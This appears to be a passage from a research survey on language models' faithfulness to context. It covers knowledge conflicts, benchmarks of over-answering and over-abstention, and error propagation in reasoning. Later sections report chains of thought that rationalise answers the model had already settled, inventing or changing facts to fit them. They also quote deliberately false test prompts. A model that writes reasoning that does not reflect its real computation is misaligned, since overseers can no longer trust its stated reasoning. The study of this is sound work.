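This test also differs from the family puzzle in that each of Jeripity Venkata's contexts contains an answer that the model can copy. The puzzle doesn't identify Tom's father, so following its context means leaving the question open. A model might be excellent at replacing a learned fact with a stated one and still fill a gap with a likely guess.

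Results from open-weight models are more mixed. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models kept the memorised answer more often. This is partly because the smallest models had not memorised some of the facts, but the trend also held for capitals, which most of the models knew.

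Wording mattered even more. Changing the question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more. A single number therefore can't describe how closely a model follows the text, and models may follow a short list of bare facts, the usual format of family puzzles, less than any other kind of context.

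### Looking for a switch inside the model

Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own queries, keys and values. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports that some heads in the later layers promote memorised answers, while others promote answers from the context. Removing heads of one type made models rely more on the other source. If these roles were fixed, developers could prevent path reuse by turning off the heads that promote memorised answers.

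An attention head's role depends on the context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified the four heads in Gemma 2B that most strongly promoted the context's answer when a single sentence contradicted a capital city the model had learned. When a whole paragraph supported the false capital, two of the four promoted the learned answer instead. Interventions also interfered with one another. In the paragraph test, removing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the learned answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

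### Names that the text has just mentioned

A false link can also come from the context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that any token in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, even a random word unrelated to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, an earlier mention could make an unlikely token 10 to 100 times more probable. Turning off 3% to 10% of the attention heads greatly reduced the effect.

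As models grow, entrainment weakens for false statements but strengthens for random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the subject of the question raised the score of the false answer about four times as much in the smallest model as in the largest. For random words, the boost more than doubled with size. Kukreja and colleagues describe the first trend as resistance to misinformation. But when the answer is supposed to come from the context, the same resistance is a failure of context faithfulness.

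True statements in a prompt can also mislead a model. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a stronger competitor to "Beijing". Zheng and Shi tested 19 kinds of relation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In about three quarters of the prompts, the model preferred the right answer without the extra sentence, and adding it measurably weakened that preference, though the model didn't necessarily answer wrongly.

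Zheng and Shi then searched for heads responsible for the effect across all the relations together. On average, turning off the top 80 heads more than restored the lost preference, and 75 of them also appeared in searches on individual relations. This suggests that much of the copying uses the same mechanism across relations. They obtained similar results in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

In the family example, entrainment and learned associations would both favour Daniel as Tom's father. Daniel's name has just appeared, and he is married to Tom's mother, whose husband would be the father in most writing about families. The text mentions no other candidate. Researchers could separate the two influences by changing "married to" to "a neighbour of" and leaving the names in place. Entrainment would still favour Daniel, but the familiar family pattern would be gone.

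## What tests of faithfulness to a text show

In most of the tests described so far, the context contained enough information to work out the answer. The text about Ruth and Tom does not, so a faithful model has to decline to answer. Declining for this reason is called abstention. Researchers test for it by giving a model a text with missing or incorrect information and checking whether its response makes only claims that the text supports.

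### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, wrote about 4,900 questions around three kinds of faulty text:

- The text lacks the answer. For example, it says how many Dallas commuters drove alone in 2009, but its figures for carpooling and public transport are from 2015. The question is which of those two groups was larger in 2009, and the correct response is "unknown".
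- The text contradicts itself. One document names the tiger in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and another as William Shakespeare. The correct response is "conflict".
- The text contradicts common knowledge. A passage describes wood as magnetic, and the question is why a branch floats on water. The correct response is the passage's explanation, that wood is magnetic.

For the first two conditions, a language model rewrote passages from ten older question sets, removing the evidence for the answer or adding evidence for a rival one, and crowd-workers checked the results. For the third, a language model wrote new passages to support wrong answers to school science questions. All the prompts included an instruction to use only the text. In the first two conditions, they also specified which word to give if the answer was missing or the documents disagreed, so the tested models had a warning that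 something might be wrong.

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released up to September 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Every model scored lower when the answer was missing than on the original passages. The drops ranged from 13.6 percentage points to 68.4, for Phi-3-medium, which fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. On contradictory documents, the GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no text, but when the passage supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. People gave the passage's answer 95% of the time on a sample of the same questions.

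The missing-answer condition is closest to the family example. For the third condition, Jeripity Venkata's more recent results are a better guide than these scores. *Thomson* (2026) still uses the first two conditions to represent incomplete case files and contradictory documents in legal work.

Warning a model about faulty texts can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to prompts with ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on the missing-answer questions but be useless, so a good test must also include texts that contain the answer.

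### Who or what judges the answers

FaithEval scores responses with a simple program that counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. A looser version also accepts phrases similar to "unknown" or "conflict". For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strict and loose versions gave missing-answer scores within one point of each other. The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it could pass a response that contains "unknown" followed by a guess.

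A trained classifier can give more detailed results. *Luna* (2024) describes one that estimates whether the text supports each token of a response and marks the stretches with low support. In principle, such a classifier could flag "Daniel is Tom's father" in a chain of thought even if the final answer happened to be right.

Other researchers use a second language model as the judge, which can handle free wording but also makes mistakes. *FaithBench* (2025) tested automatic judges against human experts, using summaries by ten language models and keeping the difficult cases, on which popular hallucination detectors disagreed. Most of the detectors were right only about half the time. This selection exaggerates their weakness, because detectors that disagree about a case can't all be right. But they may well disagree about an invented family link that sounds natural.

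### Removing one link

Suppose a text says "Ruth is Daniel's mother. Daniel is Tom's father," and the question is what Ruth is to Tom. A researcher can replace the second sentence with "Daniel lives in Leeds" and ask again. A faithful model would answer "grandmother" the first time and "I don't know" the second.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind, PFaithBench. Its multi-hop part has 1,000 questions from two older collections, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which mark the facts that each answer depends on. For each question, the researchers made an incomplete text by replacing one of those facts with an irrelevant one. They told the models to answer only from the text, and to say "I don't know" if the text lacked enough information. Another language model sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and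 abstentions.

A model can fail by over-answering (giving an answer when the text is incomplete) or by over-abstention (saying "I don't know" when the text is complete). The table gives percentages for some of the newer models on the multi-hop questions. The last column is the share of questions on which a model both answered correctly with the complete text and abstained with the incomplete one.

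| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct on complete text | Right on both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.8 | 5.6 | 84.5 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.2 | 7.2 | 81.6 | 49.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 21.9 | 20.2 | 66.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 47.0 | 3.8 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 32.2 | 5.5 | 84.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 48.8 | 3.2 | 84.1 | 40.8 |
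| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking on | 80.1 | 1.1 | 84.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 41.3 | 4.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 79.1 | 0.9 | 86.1 | 16.6 |

Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on had the best result of any model, 55.3%, which means it got at least one of the two texts wrong for about 45% of the questions. The full results cover 27 open-weight models, 12 of them tested with thinking both on and off, for a total of 39 sets of scores. In 37 of these, over-answering was more common than over-abstention on the multi-hop questions.

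Over-answering was also more common on the multi-hop questions than on a set of single-hop ones, except for the two smallest Qwen3 models with thinking on. A gap in the middle of a chain may be harder to notice than a missing answer. However, Zhang and colleagues made the single-hop texts differently, by having a language model remove or blur the key information. Two postgraduate students then checked these texts and kept only 76%. The paper reports no comparable filtering of the multi-hop texts, and all 1,000 were kept. If some of those still contained enough information for an answer, the multi-hop over-answering rates are too high.

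Models answered some questions correctly even when the text was incomplete, because the questions are about real people and places and the models could recall the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues call this internal knowledge leakage. Every model showed it, and in most model series the larger models showed it more. If the questions were about a made-up family, a model could only guess from what is typical, so the rate of over-answering might be different.

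The tendency to over-answer responds to training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning on complete and incomplete versions of the same texts, rewarding abstention on the incomplete ones. Over-answering on the multi-hop questions fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, while over-abstention rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. This suggests that the original model could often have noticed the gap. (The section on why the wrong answer is stated with confidence explains how ordinary training discourages abstention.)

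The same experiments show how a test can mislead. In another run, all the complete training texts were single-hop and all the incomplete ones were multi-hop. The resulting model abstained on 95.6% of complete multi-hop texts. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the text was sufficient to answer it. A benchmark whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources could have given this model a high score.

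### Evidence from the leading models

PFaithBench does not include closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The closest recent evidence for these comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026). Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, so that nobody was likely to have answered them before, and asked models about the state of the research. When asked to judge directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

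All six leading systems that Zyskind tested had gaps of this kind, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Their answers also overstated what related papers had established, though the models identified most of these overstatements when they checked the full texts separately. In a comparison of 22 models given identical papers, the more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

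An overstated finding is similar to an invented premise because in both cases the model attributes to a source something the source does not contain. If the result carries over to family puzzles, a leading model might write "Daniel is Tom's father" even though it would say, if asked, that the text doesn't name Tom's father. But the 8% figure measures how often the model stated plainly that a question was open, so the other 92% of answers were not necessarily false. None of the questions required following a chain of stated links.

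### When the question contains the false premise

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 multi-hop questions, each with a false premise. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The first hop is to identify those Games as Rio 2016, but the second, naming the wrestler, has no answer because no Iranian won that class there. Iran's only gold medallist in men's freestyle wrestling at those Games, Hassan Yazdani, competed at 74 kg.

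The models had four options: three plausible names, including Yazdani's, and "I do not know", which is always correct. Shafiei and colleagues report that all six models they tested did poorly. The format makes the result somewhat harder to interpret, since a model that has no information about Nemati can also choose "I do not know" and be marked right. A model that can identify the premise as false has no option for rejecting it.

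Accepting a premise and inventing one are different failures. If someone asks "Since Daniel is Tom's father, what is Ruth to Tom?", a model that answers "grandmother" has accepted the user's premise. The model has invented the premise if it was asked only what Ruth is to Tom and added that Daniel is Tom's father. It can catch an invented premise by comparing its reasoning with the text. The Olympic question has no text to check, so to correct the error the model has to recall the facts and contradict the person asking.

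A model that accepts a made-up detail in a text can go on to invent more. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a test in which researchers gave leading chatbots fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots routinely accepted the made-up term and then invented explanations of it. A one-line warning in the prompt that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors significantly. FaithEval gave its models a similar warning, but they still often answered when the text did not contain the answer, so a warning alone is unlikely to be enough.

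### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning clearly helps when the text contains every link, as it did in Pashby's kinship test.

On PFaithBench, by contrast, turning thinking on increased over-answering for 11 of the 12 Qwen models on multi-hop questions with a missing link. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered correctly on 81.0% of the complete texts with thinking on, up from 55.5%, but it also answered on 46.7% of the incomplete ones, up from 23.2%. The share of questions on which it answered with the complete text, rightly or wrongly, and abstained with the incomplete one rose only from 47.5% to 49.2%. Thinking seems to have made the model more likely to answer without making it much better at distinguishing complete texts from incomplete ones.

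The trade-off was much worse for Qwen3.6-27B. It rarely abstained on complete texts even without thinking, so thinking had little to improve there, and the same share fell from 54.4% to 20.6%. Qwen3.5-9B was the only exception, and the paper does not explain why it differs so much from the other models in its family.

By contrast, Ming and colleagues found that prompting for a chain of thought improved scores on both missing answers and contradictory documents, although the best model reached only 71.8% when the answer was missing. However, their prompt asked for a brief answer before the reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have influenced that answer. If the program that looks for the right word also scored these responses, part of the improvement could have come from their length, because a longer response is more likely to contain "unknown".

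Two studies that did not test faithfulness to a text are also relevant. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied models that can call tools, which are outside programs such as a clock or a weather service. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool that each request needed, giving the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool. A language model judged the responses, and a response counted as a hallucination if the tested model made up a tool or used the irrelevant one.

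Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to reason before using tools. This training raised its hallucination rate when no tools were available from 34.8% to 90.2%, while the same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. Training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also increased the rate. In Qwen3-8B, turning on thinking raised the hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when an irrelevant tool was available, but only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses, when there was no tool.

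Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase in invented tools. But the model trained with reasoning also learned the task far better, with its reward rising from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model trained without it. It may have invented more tools partly because training changed it more.

The second study, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), tested 11 models on medical tasks and reports that chain of thought significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. That figure does not measure how large the reductions were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the study, improved from 87.6% accuracy to more than 97%.

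Neither result settles whether models invent relationships that are missing from a text. A model should say it can't continue whether it lacks a tool or a relationship. But it can tell that a tool is missing by reading a short list, whereas it may have to follow a chain of relationships to find that one is missing. The study also rewarded small models for using tools, which could encourage them to call a tool regardless of the circumstances.

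The medical study counts a statement as a hallucination if it is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence. A chain of thought can reduce such errors by helping a model recall and check what it knows, but this doesn't help when the missing fact is about a made-up family. The study also compares prompts for the same models, so it can't show how training a model to reason affects its faithfulness.

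The best current evidence is therefore the comparison within PFaithBench, which uses the right kind of task and changes only the thinking mode. It suggests that longer reasoning helps models combine the links a text contains but makes them more likely to answer when a link is missing. The comparison covers only one developer's models, and nobody appears to have run it on the leading closed models.

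### How long do old scores hold?

Many results in this field come from models that have since been replaced. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such results go out of date. They retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect was left by the end of that period. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

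By that standard, 22 of the 50 claims (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger. A clear example of an expired claim is that language models often invent references. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely make up references when given the same prompts.

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a news report by Губайловский on the Russian site TechInsider, says that nearly half of known weaknesses disappeared, after 16 months on average. That average can include only the weaknesses that disappeared, and more than half had not, so it isn't the normal lifetime of a weakness. According to the same report, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication.

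Scientific publishing adds a further delay. FaithEval, for example, appeared at a 2025 conference with scores for models released by September 2024. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, remarks that Queen and Zou's own results would probably have been out of date after months of peer review.

These averages are a reason to distrust FaithEval's exact percentages, but they can't show whether a particular weakness has faded. Among the claims closest to this subject, the claim that models have trouble finding facts in the middle of long texts had expired, while the claim that they have trouble with two-hop questions had only weakened. Five of the nine claims about reasoning had expired.

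Comparing successive models on the same test is a better way to study missing links. On PFaithBench's multi-hop questions, over-answering fell from 53.4% in Gemma 2 27B to 38.8% in Gemma 4 31B. Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters showed no such improvement. With thinking off, the rate was 41.2% for Qwen3-32B, 48.8% for Qwen3.5-27B and 41.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. With thinking on, it rose from 52.0% in Qwen3-32B to about 80% in the two newer models.

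## Why the later steps agree with the invented link

Once a model has written "Daniel is Tom's father", the rest of its reasoning about Ruth and Tom is usually consistent with that link. This has two possible explanations. In the link-first explanation, the model adds the link and then reasons from it as it would from any other fact. In the answer-first explanation, the model has already reached the answer "grandmother" and adds a link that supports it.

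The model may invent the link first and derive the answer from it, or reach the answer first and invent the link to justify it. Both orders would produce the same text, but they need different remedies. Catching the link should also correct the answer in the first case, but in the second the model may produce another justification for the same answer.

### When the link comes first

A model's response does not mark which statements were copied from the context and which were guessed. The guess "Daniel is Tom's father" can therefore affect later steps in the same way as the given fact "Ruth is Daniel's mother".

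Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave exact definitions of the errors that result. They drew each solution as a graph in which every value depends on earlier ones, and sorted the faulty values into three kinds:

- A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs. The model concludes from Daniel's marriage to Elena that he is Tom's father.
- A propagation error is a correct step from at least one wrong input. The model concludes from the invented link that Ruth is Tom's grandmother.
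- A restoration error is a correct value that the model reached by a wrong step. In a text where Daniel really is Tom's father, the model calls him Tom's brother but still answers that Ruth is Tom's grandmother.

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, since one local error can make every value that depends on it wrong. Restoration errors were also common. When one model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. These models are obsolete, but the definitions are still useful. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on path puzzles, described earlier, contained many propagation errors.

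*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can build on mistakes they can recognise. In one test, the prompt listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was always no. GPT-4 answered "yes" to 442 of 500 questions (88.4%) and then described a route with a faulty step, such as a flight from city K to city G that was not on the list. In a new session, given the same list, GPT-4 rejected the faulty step in 417 of the 442 cases.

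In this experiment, GPT-4 nearly always began with its answer, "yes" or "no". Its error rate of far above 50% on these questions also suggests a tendency to say "yes". When Zhang and colleagues told the model to think step by step, its error rate fell to 4.2%.

The step-by-step responses also included mistakes that began with an invented link. In one, ChatGPT listed three flights out of city E although there were only two, then picked the invented flight as the only promising option. In 20 of GPT-4's 21 remaining errors, the reasoning contained a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. So the same models made errors in both orders, and the response format strongly affected how often.

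### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Besides spoiling the results that depend on it, a mistake in view may make a model more likely to commit new ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with simple addition. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, supplied one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so the measure excludes errors carried over from earlier turns.

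Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a history full of errors makes another error a likely continuation. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors, and the effect persisted in models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models kept an accurate count when each turn only added one.

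Turning on thinking mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. This result may not apply to invented links, because an invented link is in the same chain of thought that uses it. In the Qwen3 test, the conversation contained the earlier totals without the reasoning behind them, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to those totals.

Newer models can still be misled by wrong answers in a conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted an incorrect answer either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own previous response. In tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (which reasoned before answering), performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on programming problems. The model had failed the programming problems on its first attempt, so its grasp of them was weak. The inserted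 mistake was also a complete answer the model could repeat, whereas an invented link is a premise it has to reason from.

In long factual answers, unsupported claims tend to come in groups. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. The larger models still made fewer mistakes, with the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one falling from 74% to 29%.

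Difficult topics could produce such groups of errors even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. In another experiment, a stronger model influenced word choice between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This suggests a causal link, although help from a stronger model might improve any passage.

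### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of inventing a link at each hop. This number is only for illustration. If the hops are independent, the chance of at least one invention in six hops is

```
1 − (1 − 0.02)^6 = 1 − 0.886 ≈ 11%
```

If the model catches and corrects half of its inventions, the chance of an uncaught one is 1% per hop, and the total becomes

```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^6 = 1 − 0.941 ≈ 6%
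```

Sinha and colleagues solve the same equation for the chain length at which the chance of an error-free result drops to one half. That length is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p), where p is the error rate per hop. It is about 34 hops at a 2% error rate and 69 at 1%, so halving a small error rate roughly doubles that length.

These figures assume that every hop has the same risk, whatever happened at the others. In practice, the risk is uneven. Heyman and Zylberberg's models favoured particular edges, and in the text about Ruth and Tom almost all the risk lies at one point, where the text doesn't name Tom's father. The next table keeps the average at 2% per hop but concentrates the risk in fewer questions, each with six hops:

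| Questions that carry the risk | Risk per hop in those questions | Share of all chains with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 11.4% |
| One in three | 6% | 10.3% |
| One in ten | 20% | 7.4% |
| One in fifty | 100% | 2.0% |

If some questions are much more likely than others to lead to an invention, the simple formula overstates how many chains contain one. The chains that do will also tend to contain several.

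Self-conditioning increases the number of errors per chain without increasing the share of chains affected. If the risk of inventing a link is 2% per step until the first invention and higher afterwards, 11% of chains still contain at least one invention, because the extra risk arises only in chains that already have one.

It is also optimistic to assume that a model catches half of its invented links regardless of what they are. A link plausible enough for a model to write will often pass when the model checks it, so the inventions that survive are likely to be the most plausible ones.

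Dziri and colleagues include recovery in their own calculation. Let s_n be the chance that the result is correct after n steps, ε the chance of an error at a step, and c the highest chance that a step from a wrong result leads back to the right one. Then

```
s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s_(n−1) + c
```

As the chain gets longer, this upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues argue that accuracy must fall towards zero because c is much smaller than ε, since a wrong input seldom gives the right output by luck. But a model that rechecks its work can correct a wrong input without luck. With ε at 2% and c at 50%, the limit levels off at about 96%. Whether accuracy falls towards zero therefore depends on how often models notice and repair their mistakes.

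### When the answer comes first

A chain of thought ends with its answer, so the order of the text can't show whether the answer was settled earlier. To check, Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answers to four kinds of yes-or-no question from the vectors of their five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, taken just before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

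For questions about anachronisms, sports and social behaviour, the probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, which is the closest task to a family puzzle because it involves the order of objects. A chain of thought also generally improved accuracy most on this task. The models apparently worked out more of the answer while writing, as the link-first explanation requires.

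Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' vectors towards the opposite answer, which changed the answer much more often than a random push of the same size. One question put a cardinal to the left of a wren and the wren to the left of a quail, and asked whether it was plausible that the wren was second from the left. Gemma 2 2B originally answered "yes". After a push towards "no", it repeated both facts correctly but described each as information about the cardinal and the quail, then called the statement implausible. Even with the premises misdescribed this way, the conclusion did not follow from them.

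A golf example is closer to the invented link. Mel finished above Ada, who finished above Mya, and the question was whether Ada could have finished first. After a push towards "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B reversed one link, writing that Ada finished above Mel. It then validly concluded from that false premise that Ada came first.

Only a minority of the errors fit this pattern. In a sample of 200 wrong answers that the pushes had produced, an automatic judge found a false premise followed by a valid conclusion in 47. Another 108 had both a false premise and an invalid conclusion, and 40 had true premises and an invalid conclusion. The judge labeled the other five sound, which must be a mistake, since their answers were wrong. When it classified the sample again, it changed about a fifth of its labels.

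Even when these models already had an answer ready, a false step in the chain of thought could change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of the answers changed for anachronisms, and 18% to 40% for logical deduction.

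Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were harder to predict in advance for every task except anachronisms, and pushing its vectors had almost no more effect than a random push. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought itself. If so, the answer-first explanation would apply less to reasoning models, but the evidence comes from only one model.

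### Rationalisation without intervention

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for answer-first reasoning in unaltered models. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. One answer has to be "yes", but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. On the first question, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere, and on the second, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents.

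The full test had 4,834 such pairs and 15 models. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between its two questions and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The share of flagged pairs varied widely:

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
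| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The models often changed a fact to fit the answer, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. That resembles inventing a premise, but rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls. In about half of a typical model's flagged pairs, the facts changed but the argument didn't, so differences in recall could explain them. In another 18%, the model used the same facts in both answers but argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain.

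The reasoning models did well, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more flagged pairs with up to 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. Arcuschin and colleagues found that it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, while under the higher one it invented reasons for a "yes" or "no". It gave at least one undecided response on 27.1% of questions under the lower limit and on 6.5% under the higher. On PFaithBench, most Qwen models similarly shifted from abstaining to answering when thinking was turned on.

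Training may not discourage rationalisation. According to NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Pavel Izmailov, who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current methods reward a model for writing chains of thought that reflect its actual computation. A reward for the final answer alone does not distinguish an invented link from a derived one (see the first section).

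### Do reasoning models recover from a false premise?

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests whether inserting a false statement into a model's chain of thought is enough to mislead it into a wrong answer. It covers nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and uses 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved.

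In one experiment, researchers cut off each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Two were harmless: adding a correct step by another model and paraphrasing the reasoning. The other five inserted random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step, the start of unrelated reasoning, or a false mathematical fact. The model then continued from the altered text eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

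The models usually recovered, and the larger ones recovered more reliably. In a test with changes 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B passed 99.3% of the time, R1-Distill-Llama-8B 94.0% and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 65.3%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with their own reasoning in between.

In one problem, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes it 12 less than nine times the original. The false fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the problem and wrote down the correct equation.

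Recovery usually required more text. The table gives the percentage change in the length of the reasoning, not counting the inserted part:

| Model | Correct step by another model | False fact | Wikipedia passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14 | +66 | +665 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | +15 | +124 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5 | +21 | +57 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9 | +21 | +158 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1 | +15 | +54 |
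| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404 | +392 | +625 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5 | +20 | +159 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6 | +11 | +53 |
| QwQ-32B | +8 | +18 | +167 |

Seven of the nine models wrote 11% to 21% more after a false fact. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after either a false fact or a correct step, so the interruption itself seems to have caused most of its increase.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help models recover. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning and became more common right after most of the changes. The exception was paraphrasing, which preserved the content but removed many of the doubts. The models then continued in the same assertive style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

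These results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning models accept whatever appears in their chain of thought. The same paper reports that many reasoning models are better than older models at locating the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. On logical deduction, o3 located it 82.7% of the time and GPT-4 40.7%, although R1-Distill-Llama-70B located it only 25.0% of the time.

### Why a family link may be harder to reject

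An invented family link differs from the inserted mathematical fact in several ways, and most of them make it harder to catch.

A model can test the mathematical claim with an example. Nine times 23 is 207, whereas 10 less than 523 is 513, so the claim is false. The model can't refute "Daniel is Tom's father" with a calculation like this. The original three sentences don't contradict it, so to reject it the model has to notice that they don't support it either. Edges and flights are in between, because the model can check them against a complete list.

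Which model wrote the statement also matters. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the false facts, and the tested models sometimes responded with "wait" even to a correct step that Qwen had written. An unprompted invention, by contrast, is a sentence to which the model assigned a high probability. Whatever association led the model to write "father" will probably also lead it to accept the word on review.

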